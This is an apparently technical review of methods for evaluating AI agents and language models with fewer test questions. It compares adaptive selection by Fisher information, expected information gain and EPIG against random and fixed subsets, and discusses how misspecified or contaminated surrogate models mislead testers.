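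She and Lin compared the methods on a company's own data-analysis agent. They calibrated on 287 runs from the first 28 days and tested on 287 runs from the next 24 days, so no method could learn from the test period. They tried 12 budgets, from 10 to 400 of the 519 questions, and averaged the random-sampling results over 20 draws.

The first adaptive method used the Rasch model and picked the question with the most Fisher information. The second modeled each run as having several abilities and chose questions by D-optimality, to reduce uncertainty about all the abilities together. The table shows the average error in the estimated full pass rate, in percentage points. The last column shows how many random questions would be needed to match the second method's error, estimated by interpolation.

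| Questions | Random | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities | Random questions needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.48 | 10.94 | 5.07 | about 40 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 6.46 | 2.81 | about 110 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.92 | 1.97 | about 180 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.37 | 1.03 | about 330 |

With several abilities, the adaptive test beat random sampling at every budget. To do equally well, it needed about a quarter as many questions as random sampling at the smallest budget, and more than half as many at a budget of 200. With one ability, it did worse than random sampling at every budget up to 75 questions.

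Here too, the random samples were scored by their plain pass rate, while the adaptive tests used a fitted IRT model to predict the results of the questions they skipped. She and Lin didn't try that model with random questions, so these figures don't show how much the choice of questions contributed.

One fixed list was built by grouping questions according to how earlier runs had done on them and taking one from each group, and it used a similar IRT predictor. At 50 questions its error was 2.77 points, about the same as the best adaptive method's 2.81, but at 100 the adaptive method had the lower error (1.97 against 2.46). From 200 questions on, the grouped list did worse than random sampling, while the difficulty-based list that the company deployed still did better than random sampling (1.40 against 1.79 at 200).

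She and Lin also tested whether a tester can skip questions with predictable results. Their *caching* method used the past seven days of results to find questions that nearly always passed or nearly always failed, and filled in the usual result instead of running them. When it ran 69% of the benchmark, it missed the full score by 1.54 points, while random samples of 67% missed by only 0.93. Treating near-certain results as certain probably causes small errors in the same direction, so they add up. Caching did much better at ranking runs, which fits this explanation, because an error that all runs share doesn't change their order.

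### The same predictor for both

*Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) has the cleanest comparison. Johnson and Helm used the published results of 107 agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and of 65 agents on the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. To predict an agent's full score, they calibrated on the other agents, leaving out any that used the same family of models.

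They fitted a two-parameter IRT model and applied it to both random tasks and tasks chosen for their Fisher information. Their selection rule averages this information over the posterior for the agent's ability, so it suits short tests better than a rule that uses a single estimate of ability. The random results are averages over 50 draws, and errors are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Tasks run | Random, pass rate | Random, IRT | Adaptive, IRT |
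|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1 | 44.2 | 12.7 | 8.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 17.5 | 8.8 | 6.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 8.2 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1 | 39.6 | 13.7 | 11.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5 | 16.4 | 9.7 | 6.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 20 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 3.9 |

Adaptive choice beat random sampling in all six cases, but the predictor reduced the error more than adaptive choice did. With 20 SWE-bench tasks, the predictor reduced the error by 3.4 points and adaptive choice reduced it by another 1.4. On Terminal-Bench, the two reductions were 2.1 and 1.3 points.

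The errors at 5 and 20 tasks are 25% to 31% lower with adaptive choice. By the square-root rule, random sampling with the same predictor would need about twice as many tasks to match them. The theory predicts a constant factor of this sort.

Some of this gain may not come from adapting. The first task has to be chosen before there are any results, so with a budget of one task the "adaptive" test is a well-chosen fixed task. It still cut the SWE-bench error from 12.7 to 8.0 points. Guessing the average score of the earlier agents, without running any tasks, would give an error of 13.9 points.

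Testers need the predictor when they don't choose tasks at random. On Terminal-Bench, the plain pass rate on 20 adaptively chosen tasks differed from the full-benchmark score by 13.2 points, compared with 7.3 for 20 random tasks. This is the selection bias described in the previous section.

Johnson and Helm mainly wanted to save tests in another way, by learning more from each one. A language model summarises the record of what an agent did on a task, and their method predicts a high score if the agent behaved like earlier agents with high scores. With one random SWE-bench task, combining these summaries with IRT gave an error of 8.1 points, almost the same as choosing the task well and recording only a pass or a fail. Choosing the task well and also using the summaries reduced the error to 6.2 points. With 20 well-chosen tasks, the summaries no longer helped on SWE-bench.

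### Fixed subsets for agents

Fixed lists can also be compared with random sampling, and they are an alternative to adaptive choice. Ndzomga compared the rule that keeps only tasks with a 30–70% historical pass rate against random and stratified samples of the same size. The agents under test did not influence which tasks were chosen. The table gives the rank correlation with the full benchmark, averaged over several ways of splitting the agents. The random figures are averages over 100 samples. The last column shows how strongly agents' results on one task correlate with their results on another.

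| Benchmark | Tasks run | 30–70% rule | Random | Stratified | Correlation between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 of 89 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.30 |
| SWE-bench Verified (short version) | 20 of 50 | 0.920 | 0.903 | 0.902 | 0.29 |
| USACO | 81 of 307 | 0.938 | 0.924 | 0.914 | 0.17 |
| GAIA | 77 of 165 | 0.946 | 0.938 | 0.930 | 0.15 |
| CoreBench Hard | 14 of 45 | 0.901 | 0.780 | 0.741 | 0.10 |
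| TAU-bench Airline | 27 of 50 | 0.944 | 0.860 | 0.874 | 0.08 |
| Online Mind2Web | 86 of 300 | 0.921 | 0.808 | 0.798 | 0.03 |

The rule never did worse than random sampling. Its advantage was tiny on the first four benchmarks and large on the last three. Those three have the weakest correlations between tasks, so a random task reveals little about how an agent does on the others. Seven benchmarks are too few to be sure of this pattern, especially since the budgets differed.

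Ndzomga reports a larger overall gap, with averages of 0.910 for the rule and 0.816 for random sampling. Those averages include SciCode, where only four tasks fell in the middle band and random samples of four did very poorly. Without SciCode, the averages are 0.936 and 0.885. Stratified sampling has a higher overall average than random sampling, at 0.875, because it has no SciCode result. On the seven benchmarks in the table, it did slightly worse than random sampling.

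Ndzomga also calls random sampling unusable because its results vary so much. On Mind2Web, the correlation ranged from 0.543 to 0.962. This variation is a drawback for someone who will draw only one sample. But comparing averages is fairer, because the lowest figure is the worst of hundreds of results, while the rule has just one result for each way of splitting the agents.

Most of the rule's success came from leaving out the hardest tasks, which almost every agent fails. Running just the easiest tasks gave an overall average of 0.894, and running just the hardest gave 0.638.

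*CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) selects a subset of benchmark tasks to measure agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The method describes each task by how earlier agents scored on it and whether they completed it. A search then swaps tasks in and out of the subset to minimise its *energy distance* from the full benchmark, which is small when the subset's tasks resemble those in the full benchmark but don't duplicate each other. To check the method, the researchers left out one agent at a time, chose the subset from the other agents' results, and compared the left-out agent's score on the subset with its score on the full benchmark.

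Aggarwal and colleagues report that, with 32 of the 295 tasks in the OSWorld benchmark, the energy method had a mean error of 4.42 points, compared with 5.08 for stratified random sampling and 8.08 for a method inspired by IRT. By the square-root rule, stratified sampling would need about 42 tasks to match the energy method's error with 32. The IRT-inspired method did far worse than stratified sampling, probably because the tasks that best separate strong agents from weak ones don't represent the benchmark as a whole.

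This check is less strict than Johnson and Helm's, because removing one agent can leave others that use the same model. Aggarwal and colleagues then looked for the smallest subset that kept a rank correlation of at least 0.95, and required the sizes just above and below it to pass as well. They needed 50 of the 295 tasks on OSWorld but 52 of the 63 on its harder successor, OSWorld 2.0.

### Stronger models than before

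Calibration uses old systems, but testers usually care most about new ones. Zhang and colleagues tested prediction methods on models stronger than those used for calibration. Predictions got markedly worse, and few methods still beat the plain average of a random sample. The researchers conclude that benchmark prediction "fails just when it is most needed". Bowyer and colleagues found the same when they tested stronger models, with one exception.

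The exception in both studies is a method that Zhang and colleagues introduced. It is based on augmented inverse propensity weighting, which starts from predictions and corrects them using a random sample. It consistently beat the plain average, even for stronger models, but the gains were modest.

Old results can mislead when a new model is stronger than the earlier ones. If every earlier model failed a group of 50 questions, the calibration data can't show which of them a stronger model will pass. A rule that selects informative questions will skip the whole group, and a predictor may predict that the new model fails all 50. A random sample includes questions from the group in proportion to its size, so the new model's successes there count toward its score.

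Small changes are less of a problem. She and Lin used their deployed list, without recalibrating it, on 299 runs of five other kinds of agent. At 200 questions, the list's error was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random sampling. They did not include the adaptive tests in this check. Ndzomga warns that a sudden jump in ability can make a selection of tasks outdated faster than gradual progress does, and recommends rerunning the full benchmark when this happens.

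### The studies together

None of these studies chose tests by EIG. The adaptive methods used Fisher information, either directly or through D-optimality, and the others used lists of tests fixed in advance.

| Study | System under test | Budget | Selection rule | Random baseline | Error, chosen against random | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She and Lin | Data-analysis agent | 100 of 519 | Adaptive, Fisher information, one ability | Plain pass rate | 2.92 against 2.94 points | About equal |
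| She and Lin | Data-analysis agent | 100 of 519 | Adaptive, D-optimality, several abilities | Plain pass rate | 1.97 against 2.94 points | Adaptive |
| She and Lin | Data-analysis agent | 100 of 519 | Fixed, spread over difficulty | Plain pass rate | 2.65 against 2.94 points | Fixed |
| Johnson and Helm | 107 coding agents | 20 of 100 | Adaptive, Fisher information | Same IRT predictor | 3.4 against 4.8 points | Adaptive |
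| Johnson and Helm | 65 command-line agents | 20 of 89 | Adaptive, Fisher information | Same IRT predictor | 3.9 against 5.2 points | Adaptive |
| Ndzomga | Agents on seven benchmarks | 14 to 86 | Fixed, 30–70% pass rate | Mean of 100 samples | Rank correlation 0.936 against 0.885 | Fixed |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Computer-use agents | 32 of 295 | Fixed, energy distance | Stratified | 4.42 against 5.08 points | Fixed |
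| Aggarwal and colleagues | Computer-use agents | 32 of 295 | IRT-inspired | Stratified | 8.08 against 5.08 points | Random |
| Zhang and colleagues | Language models on 19 benchmarks | Small subsets | 11 prediction methods | Random questions plus regression | Not a single figure | Random, against most methods |

The comparisons that did use EIG come from other settings. In the robot experiments, it reduced the effort needed to estimate average performance. In SEED-SET, it slightly improved a search guided mostly by the stakeholder's preferences.

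### When adaptive choice is worth it

A small budget favors adaptive selection over random sampling, but only with a good surrogate. The two adaptive methods in She and Lin had the same calibration data, but at 10 questions one had less than half the error of random sampling and the other did slightly worse than random. With little evidence from the new system, both the choice of questions and the final prediction depend heavily on the surrogate. At 400 questions, both methods beat random sampling and were 0.13 points apart.

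More calibration data also helps. When Johnson and Helm reduced the number of earlier agents from 107 to 20, the error of their combined method on five random SWE-bench tasks rose from 6.3 to 8.1 points. Too little calibration data may also help explain the adaptive test's poor result on SafetyBench. But She and Lin's fixed list didn't need many earlier runs. At 200 questions, a list based on the last day's 14 runs had an error of 1.41 points, compared with 1.40 for a list based on all 287.

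Whether a test targets ability or accuracy matters less than theory might suggest. Some earlier adaptive tests for language models measured ability well but predicted accuracy poorly. Johnson and Helm's adaptive tests still predicted the full score better than random tests did, because their statistical model included a fitted curve that converts ability into a score.

Whether adaptive testing saves more questions than calibration uses depends on how often the tester will use it. She and Lin's 287 calibration runs used about 149,000 questions. At 200 questions per run, their best adaptive method saves about 130 questions compared with an equally accurate random sample. If the company had made the calibration runs only for this purpose, it would have needed more than 1,100 further runs to save as many questions as calibration used. But it already had the results, and developing and monitoring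 the agent produces tens of thousands of evaluation runs.

Ndzomga's rule requires less initial testing. It is usable after five to ten agents have been tested on every task, and stable after about 15. On the 50 software-repair tasks, it saves a median of $94.50 per agent compared with running the full set. Testing the first ten agents in full therefore costs about $945 more than testing them on random subsets the same size as the rule's. That is reasonable for a leaderboard expected to add a hundred more agents, but a tester with three models to compare and no earlier results would do better to spend the money on more random tests.

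## When is the most informative test the wrong one to run?

The test with the highest expected information gain in the pool can reveal almost nothing about the number the tester will report. This happens when she calculates the gain for a quantity other than the one she needs to know.

Say the company wants to report what share of 1,000 coding tasks its agent would pass. Of these, 950 are ordinary tasks with the same pass rates as test B, 20% for a weak agent and 80% for a strong one. The other 50 use COBOL, an old programming language. The company thinks the agent has a 50% chance of knowing COBOL, whether it is weak or strong. An agent passes 95% of the COBOL tasks if it knows the language and 5% if it doesn't.

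If the target is everything unknown about the agent, a COBOL task has an EIG of 0.714 bits and an ordinary task has 0.278, so the company would start with COBOL. But whether the agent knows COBOL changes its expected score by only 4.5 points, while whether it is weak or strong changes it by 57 points.

### Seven imaginary benchmarks

*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) studies a similar problem with whole benchmarks. A tester has earlier models' scores on many benchmarks. She runs a new model on a few of them and predicts its other scores by linear regression, using the correlations between benchmarks. She has to choose which benchmarks to run before running any of them.

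Two of the selection rules are based on information measures. The *entropy* rule picks the set of benchmarks whose scores are jointly most uncertain. If running a benchmark reveals its score exactly, this is the same as maximising EIG about the full list of scores. The *mutual information* rule picks the set whose scores carry the most information about the scores of the benchmarks left out.

Smola tries the rules on an imaginary suite of seven benchmarks:

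- three chemistry tests that are nearly duplicates
- two benchmarks that correlate weakly with chemistry
- a slightly noisy average of those two
- an outlier that correlates with nothing

Suppose the chemistry tests have a correlation of 0.95 with each other and 0.2 with each of the two weakly related benchmarks, which are uncorrelated with each other. The average of the two benchmarks then has a correlation of 0.7 with each benchmark and 0.28 with each chemistry test.

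| Benchmark | Variance that one chemistry test leaves unexplained | Variance that the other six explain together | Average share it explains of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another chemistry test | 10% | 93% | 33% |
| Weakly related benchmark | 96% | 96% | 10% |
| Average of the two | 92% | 98% | 20% |
| Outlier | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Smola rescales all benchmarks to the same variance, so seven benchmarks tie for the entropy rule's first pick. Smola breaks the tie by choosing the benchmark that explains the most, a chemistry test. The entropy rule then picks the outlier because the chemistry scores give no information about it, even though the outlier doesn't help to predict any other benchmark.

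The mutual information rule picks the average first. Mutual information is symmetric, so the benchmark that the others predict best also carries the most information about them. Here most of that information is about the sum of the average's two parts. The average gives this sum almost exactly but leaves 51% of the variance of each part unexplained. The rule then picks two chemistry tests in a row, although they are nearly the same.

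### Coverage instead of information

Smola recommends scoring a selection by how well it predicts every benchmark, and calls such scores *coverage objectives*. One of them, *explained variance*, adds up the share of each benchmark's variance that the selected benchmarks explain:

F(A) = Σⱼ R²(j | A)

Here A is the selected set and R²(j | A) is the share for benchmark j. Another, *facility location*, credits each benchmark only with its best single predictor in the set:

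F(A) = Σⱼ max over i in A of max(rᵢⱼ, 0)

where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between benchmarks i and j. Both objectives start with a chemistry test and then add the average. With the correlations above, this pair explains 56% of the variance in the other five benchmarks, compared with 39% for a chemistry test and the outlier.

If the correlations are right, then among sets of tests of the same size, the one that explains the most variance also has the lowest expected squared error per predicted score. Entropy and mutual information depend on logarithms, so they reflect only the factor by which variance shrinks. Reducing a variance from 0.02 to 0.01 gains half a bit, the same as reducing one from 1 to 0.5, even though the second reduction lowers the squared error 50 times as much. The mutual information rule targets the scores the tester wants to predict, but its measure of uncertainty doesn't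 match her squared error.

### Eleven tables of real scores

Smola tested the rules on 11 tables of published scores. In each of 50 splits, he computed the correlations from about 90% of the models and treated the rest as new models. The table below shows the R² of the predictions when each rule was used to choose five benchmarks. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than predicting each benchmark's average score.

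| Scores | Models | Benchmarks | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information | Entropy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 5,452 | 57 | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| MTEB (text embedding) | 263 | 56 | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
| Nine leaderboards combined | 118 | 114 | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| BenchPress | 83 | 49 | 0.053 | −0.085 | −0.059 | −0.300 | 0.120 |

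The 11 tables cover 32 settings, each with three, five or ten benchmarks chosen. Facility location significantly outperformed mutual information in 15 of them and entropy in 15, and was never significantly worse than either. Explained variance was significantly better than facility location in six, but by at most 0.005. Some of the tables share data and Smola didn't correct for multiple comparisons, so these are not 32 independent confirmations.

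The combined leaderboards show the same problem as the imaginary suite. The mutual information rule nearly always began with the overall score of Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark. The other benchmarks together explained an estimated 95% of the variance in that score, but the score alone predicted them with an R² of only 0.17. The explained variance rule usually began with MMLU's astronomy subject, which had an R² of 0.53.

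Smola also checked two other explanations. A randomised search with a stronger guarantee might have helped if the rule were bad at finding sets with high mutual information, but it predicted no better. Poor estimates of the correlations can't be the whole explanation, because both information rules also did worse than facility location on MMLU, where no scores are missing.

Poor estimates explain the results on BenchPress, where no method significantly beat random selection. BenchPress collects scores from papers and model announcements, and two thirds of the possible scores are missing. The estimated correlations implied an R² of 0.756 for the explained-variance selection, but the actual R² was −0.085.

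The entropy rule can also favor a benchmark because its scores are unusual. In a simulation of leaked test questions, Smola raised the scores of 30% of the models on one benchmark by a fifth of the scale. The leak made that benchmark's scores harder to predict, so the entropy rule chose it among its first five in 90% of the MTEB runs, while the coverage objectives never did.

Coverage objectives can also target the wrong tasks. Smola left out each type of MTEB task in turn, and the tasks chosen by facility location then predicted the missing type no better than randomly chosen tasks did (R² of 0.668 against 0.676). The R² rose to 0.707 when the objective included the missing tasks among those to predict, even though the tester still ran none of them.

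An earlier version of the paper recommended mutual information because it beat entropy when the tester chose only a few benchmarks. Smola withdrew this recommendation after finding that benchmarks had tied for the entropy rule's first pick and rounding errors had decided between them. When explained variance broke the tie instead, mutual information didn't beat entropy in any of the 50 MMLU splits where the tester chose one benchmark. The earlier version also hadn't tested facility location.

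The study doesn't show how well EIG works in an adaptive test, because every rule chose whole benchmarks in advance instead of using one result to choose the next. Smola also didn't test methods that select individual questions with IRT. The results apply to a tester who wants accurate predictions on average. Someone searching for failures might be right to run the outlier, since no other benchmark could reveal a weakness there.

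### Too many hard tasks

Choosing individual tasks for how informative they are can cause similar problems. In *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) chose 10% of the tasks from each of four versions of SWE-bench and used the results to predict an agent's full score. They trained their item response theory (IRT) model on earlier agents' results and on summaries of how those agents had worked on each task.

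One study found that maximising Fisher information alone tends to pick tasks that are too hard and too similar. Its method therefore sorts the tasks into bands by earlier agents' pass rates, gives each band a share of the budget proportional to its size, and takes the most informative tasks within each band.

Dropping the bands and taking the most informative tasks overall raised the average error in the predicted score from 4.1 to 17.6 points. The Kendall correlation between predicted and true rankings fell only from 0.888 to 0.825. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order fell from about 94% to 91%. Fisher information here is about ability, so it makes sense that the ranking suffered less. A set of hard tasks can rank agents correctly but still poorly predict how many easy tasks they would pass.

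The bands may not be the whole explanation. Another method used clustering to group tasks by pass rate, and its error was 17.1 points, almost as large as the error without bands. Two of the four benchmarks had results from only 14 agents. As in Smola's study, the lists were fixed in advance.

### Information about predictions

A tester can keep using EIG and change the target to the outcomes she wants to predict. The *expected predictive information gain* (EPIG) of a test x is

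EPIG(x) = E_x* [ I(y; y* | x, x*, D) ]

Here x* is a task drawn at random from the ones she cares about, y* is its unknown outcome, and D is the results so far. The formula measures how much she would learn about y*, on average, from the result of x. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea to David MacKay, who called it mean marginal information gain in 1992.

In the COBOL example, the result of one COBOL task gives 0.547 bits about another COBOL task but no information about the ordinary tasks. Only 5% of tasks use COBOL, so a COBOL task's EPIG is about 0.027 bits. An ordinary task gives 0.096 bits about another ordinary task, but ordinary tasks make up 95% of the pool, so the EPIG of one is about 0.091 bits. The company would now start with an ordinary task.

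EPIG would also avoid the outlier in Smola's imaginary suite. If x* is one of the other six benchmarks, a chemistry test has an EPIG of 0.58 bits, the average has 0.19 and the outlier has zero. Smola did not test this rule on the real scores.

*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* shows that measurements can provide a lot of information about a system's overall behaviour but almost none about the predictions the tester needs. Its example uses a Gaussian process whose noise variance equals its signal variance. Suppose a tester wants to predict a robot's score at settings between 0 and 1, but measures it at 10, 20, 30, ..., 100. The scores at these settings are almost unrelated, so each measurement adds about half a bit of information about the robot's overall behaviour, or 5 bits in total. But the tester learns practically nothing about the settings between 0 and 1. With more measurements,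 spaced further apart, the information about overall behaviour grows without limit while the information about those settings shrinks to zero.

The paper also found that the usual form of BALD, which targets the model's parameters, gave worse predictions as the pool grew. A larger pool contains more obscure examples, and BALD tends to choose them. EPIG had its biggest advantage when much of the pool was irrelevant. These experiments were about choosing training data, which the tester also does when she chooses tests whose results will improve her surrogate.

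To compute EPIG for pass/fail tests, the tester draws M target tasks and then draws K values of the unknowns from her posterior. For each pair of candidate and target, she estimates the probability that the system passes both by averaging the product of the two pass probabilities over the K values. With 500 candidates, 100 targets and 1,000 values, this takes 50 million products. If the targets come from the candidate pool, she can reuse the 500,000 pass probabilities that BALD needs, so the extra work is mostly multiplication.

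*When, Where, How* (2026) computes EPIG without drawing values from a posterior. Its surrogate is a pretrained network for tabular data, which predicts from the results in its input and needs no retraining. The tester adds each candidate to the input, once with each possible outcome, and checks how the predictions for the targets change. With 500 pass/fail candidates, this takes about 1,000 extra network runs per round.

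EPIG isn't quite right for someone who wants the average score on a fixed set of tasks. Like EIG, it assigns no value to running a task that every agent has a 50% chance of passing, even though the result counts towards the average.

### Choosing tests by the later decision

Another way to keep the Bayesian approach is to score a test by the decision the tester will make after seeing the result. If ℓ(a, θ) is the loss from action a when the truth is θ, the expected loss after test x is

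L(x) = E_y [ minₐ E_θ[ ℓ(a, θ) | D, x, y ] ]

For each possible outcome of a test x, the evaluator finds the action with the lowest expected loss, then averages these losses over the outcomes to get L(x). The best test is the one with the lowest L(x).

In the earlier release example, the company withheld its agent only if the probability of "strong" fell below 18%. This threshold would be right if releasing a weak agent cost $18,000 and withholding a strong one cost $82,000. With no test, the company releases the agent and expects to lose $9,000. Test B leaves this expected loss unchanged, and test A reduces it to $8,960. The company should therefore pay up to $40 for test A and nothing for test B.

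This calculation is easy with two outcomes and two actions. It becomes much harder when the tester plans 30 tests and the action is an estimate that could be any number, because she has to find the best estimate for every possible record of results. ACTION-BED, the method by Rossa and colleagues, replaces this search with its decision network, π_a, which turns the full record h into an action. Training adjusts π_a and the design policy, π_d, to minimise

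E_θ,h [ ℓ( π_a(h), θ ) ]

where h is a record simulated with π_d from a system whose true value is θ. Each simulation gives one loss, and the average of these losses is an unbiased estimate of the objective. The tester never has to compute a posterior.

Rossa and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, minimising any such loss is equivalent to reducing some measure of uncertainty. For squared error, the measure is variance.

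One of their experiments is a clear case of the wrong target. The task was to identify a handwritten digit from five small patches of its image, chosen by a policy. DAD, the EIG-maximising policy described earlier, needs an explicit formula for the probability of each outcome, so it could target only the image itself and chose patches that were informative about the pixels. A classifier trained on those patches was right 81.8% of the time, compared with 71.4% for random patches. Accuracy was 95.1% with a version of DAD that could target the digit's identity and 97.4% with ACTION-BED. The methods differ in more than their targets, so the target may not explain the whole gap.

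The second example is locating two hidden sources with 30 measurements. Here ACTION-BED minimised the squared error of the estimated positions, and the other methods used estimators trained for the same loss.

| Method | Information, lower and upper bound (nats) | Mean squared error | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTION-BED | 11.6 to 12.8 | 0.0055 | 1,171 |
| DAD | 12.9 to 16.4 | 0.056 | 1,214 |
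| ALINE | 14.8 to 17.0 | 0.0021 | 2,962 |
| Random | 8.3 to 8.5 | 0.224 | 31 |

DAD collected more information than ACTION-BED but had ten times the error. ALINE, which also maximises EIG, had the lowest error but took about two and a half times as long to train. So a policy that maximises information can still be the best choice for a particular loss.

ACTION-BED needs a surrogate that can simulate results and a loss that changes smoothly with the action. The simulated results must also change smoothly with the choice of test, or the tester needs a formula for how their probabilities depend on that choice. Pass/fail results jump from one value to the other, so she would need the formula, which IRT provides.

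She also has to choose the loss before training. In the source-finding problem, a version of ACTION-BED trained on a loss that gives extra credit for very precise estimates gained at least 17.1 nats of information, more than any method in the table, but its mean squared error was 0.028, five times that of the version trained on squared error. When Rossa and colleagues paired one version's tests with another version's estimator, the estimates became much worse, so a tester who changes her loss can't just swap in an estimator from another run.

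## What happens when the model behind the choice is wrong?

A tester who sets out to learn the right thing can still get the wrong answer if her surrogate model predicts outcomes badly. Statisticians call a model *misspecified* if no setting of its unknowns describes the system correctly. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) point out in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* that misspecification affects an adaptive test twice, because the tester uses the model both to choose the data and to interpret them. She may therefore never run the tests that would reveal the mistake.

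### A memorised test

Suppose the company's agent is weak, but its training data included test B and the solution, so it now passes B every time. In the surrogate, weak agents still have a 20% chance of passing B and strong ones an 80% chance. B starts with an EIG of 0.278 bits, far above A and C, and still has the highest EIG after one pass (0.182 bits) and after two (0.065 bits), so the company keeps choosing it. After the third pass, the surrogate's probability that the agent is strong reaches 98.5%, and the company stops testing and wrongly labels the agent strong.

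These results don't look odd, because a strong agent has a 51% chance of passing B three times in a row. Only other tasks that weak agents usually fail could expose the memorisation, and the company hasn't run any.

| Plan | Results | Probability of "strong" |
|---|---|---|
| Always run the test with the highest EIG | Three passes on B | 98.5% |
| Allow a 10% chance that the agent has memorised B | Three passes on B | 84% |
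| Run A, B and C once each | Three passes | 81% |
| Run B and two unfamiliar tasks with the same pass rates | One pass, two fails | 20% |

The third plan keeps the company below its 95% threshold, but mainly because A and C provide so little information. Only the last plan points to the right label. A weak agent has a 64% chance of failing both unfamiliar tasks.

With a cap of one run per test, the company would choose the last plan. The surrogate treats repeats of B as independent, so a second run of B has the same EIG as a first run of a similar task. The cap therefore loses no EIG if the pool has enough similar tasks. If the next best tasks have pass rates of 25% and 75%, a strong agent that passes everything still needs only three tests to reach 95%, although testing will take slightly longer on average.

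The second plan uses two models, one with memorisation and one without. However often the agent passes B, the company's belief in "strong" never rises above 84%. After two passes, another run of B has an EIG of only 0.001 bits, compared with 0.007 for A, so the company would switch tests without a cap. If it allows the same 10% chance of memorisation for each of three different tasks, three passes raise its belief to 96%, so allowing for memorisation requires no extra tests in that case. But the company has to think of memorisation in advance.

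A predictive check can catch errors that nobody thought of. The company holds back five tasks with the same pass rates as B, predicts the results, and then runs them. At 98.5% "strong", the surrogate gives a 1.8% chance of four or more fails. A weak agent that hasn't seen the tasks has a 74% chance of failing that many. The check takes five tests, and the company has to compare the results with the prediction before updating. If it only applied Bayes' rule to four fails and a pass, its belief would return to 50%, and it might never notice that the model was wrong.

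### Wrong outcome curves

The same problem can arise without any memorisation. Suppose a robot's true average score is x², where x is the brightness of the room, from 0 to 1. The tester assumes a straight line. In a straight-line model with constant noise, the most informative tests are at the two ends, so she runs half her tests in the darkest setting and half in the brightest.

With enough tests, her line is y = x. It overestimates the score at every brightness between the two ends, and gives an average score of 50% over all settings when the true average is 33%. Its root-mean-square error is 18 points. More tests at the ends can't reduce this error, because the line already fits both ends exactly. Random tests would lead her to the line y = x − 1/6, which has the right average and a root-mean-square error of 7.5 points.

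In simulations for *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) fitted a straight line to data from a quadratic curve, using 100 tests in each of 1,000 simulated experiments. Tests chosen by EIG led to worse predictions than random tests. When the fitted model was quadratic, or cubic, which includes the quadratic as a special case, the model learned faster with tests chosen by EIG than with random tests, and ended up equally accurate with either.

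The harm from unrepresentative tests grew with the distance between the true curve and the best straight line. The tests themselves stayed the same, because in this kind of model the choice of tests doesn't depend on the results.

Sloman and colleagues simulated people choosing between gambles, and again found that random gambles led to better predictions than gambles chosen by EIG. The model assumed that people maximise expected utility, but the simulated people followed prospect theory, which describes real choices better.

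One remedy is for the robot tester to fit a more flexible curve by adding a squared term. The most informative plan then puts about a third of the tests at each end and a third in the middle, where a bend would show. If the straight line was right after all, she needs 50% more tests to measure its slope as well as the straight-line plan would.

Another remedy is to assume more noise. When Sloman and colleagues raised the assumed standard deviation from 100 to 1,000, the selected tests no longer did worse than random sampling. They then kept the original tests and changed only the noise assumed when interpreting the results, and the improvement was almost the same. The improvement therefore came from drawing weaker conclusions rather than from choosing better tests. Assuming ten times the noise also means running 100 times as many tests to reach the same stated precision.

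*Bayesian decision-theoretic design of experiments under an alternative model* (Overstall and McGree, 2019) describes how to choose tests with one model and analyse the results with another. For example, a tester could choose tasks with a detailed model that allows for memorisation, but report ability from a simple IRT model. When the design model allowed for departures from the fitted curve, the chosen experiments were a compromise between the usual Bayesian design and one spread evenly over the whole range. This compromise again loses some precision if the simple curve was right.

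### Reserving some random tests

Tang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the squared error of a model's predictions. The bound starts with the square of the largest error made by the best version of the model, plus terms for limited data. This sum is multiplied by the largest ratio, across all kinds of task, between a kind's share of use and its share of the tests. If ordinary coding tasks make up 95% of use but only 5% of tests, this ratio is 19.

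A tester who draws 10% of her tests at random from real use keeps the ratio at or below 10 for every kind of task. She gives up at most ten informative tests in every 100, and the random ones also let her reweight the score. Tang and colleagues do not establish how tight the bound is, so the actual benefit may be smaller.

They also propose a new acquisition function that multiplies EIG by two other factors. One favours tests that make the whole set more representative. The other favours tests where the current model disagrees with a second model fitted to the same results, because data from those tests may offset the model's built-in error. On a straight-line problem like the robot's, this function beat both plain EIG and random sampling. It also did best at locating hidden sources and at measuring how a drug moves through the body, even though its tests there were the least representative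 of any method's, so representativeness can't fully explain its success. The function requires no extra tests, but the tester must choose two settings for it.

### Corrupted results and wrong noise

Choosing tests by EIG can also go wrong when the results contain random errors. In *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) simulated using 30 measurements to search for two hidden objects. When they corrupted some of the measurements, the search guided by EIG measured in poor places and failed to locate both objects.

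Their alternative replaces Bayes' rule with

new belief ∝ old belief × exp(−ω × loss)

where the loss measures how badly a value of the target fits the outcome, and ω sets how much each result counts. If the loss is minus the logarithm of the outcome's probability and ω is 1, this is Bayes' rule. The method also uses the same loss when it computes the expected gain.

With the same loss and ω = 0.5, three passes on B would give 89% instead of 98.5%, and the company would need five passes to reach 95%. An agent that has memorised B will pass all five, so the company would still reach the wrong answer, only later. Another version of the loss gives less weight to outcomes far from the prediction. This suits corrupted measurements, but it needs outcomes on a continuous scale, so it can't directly handle pass-or-fail results.

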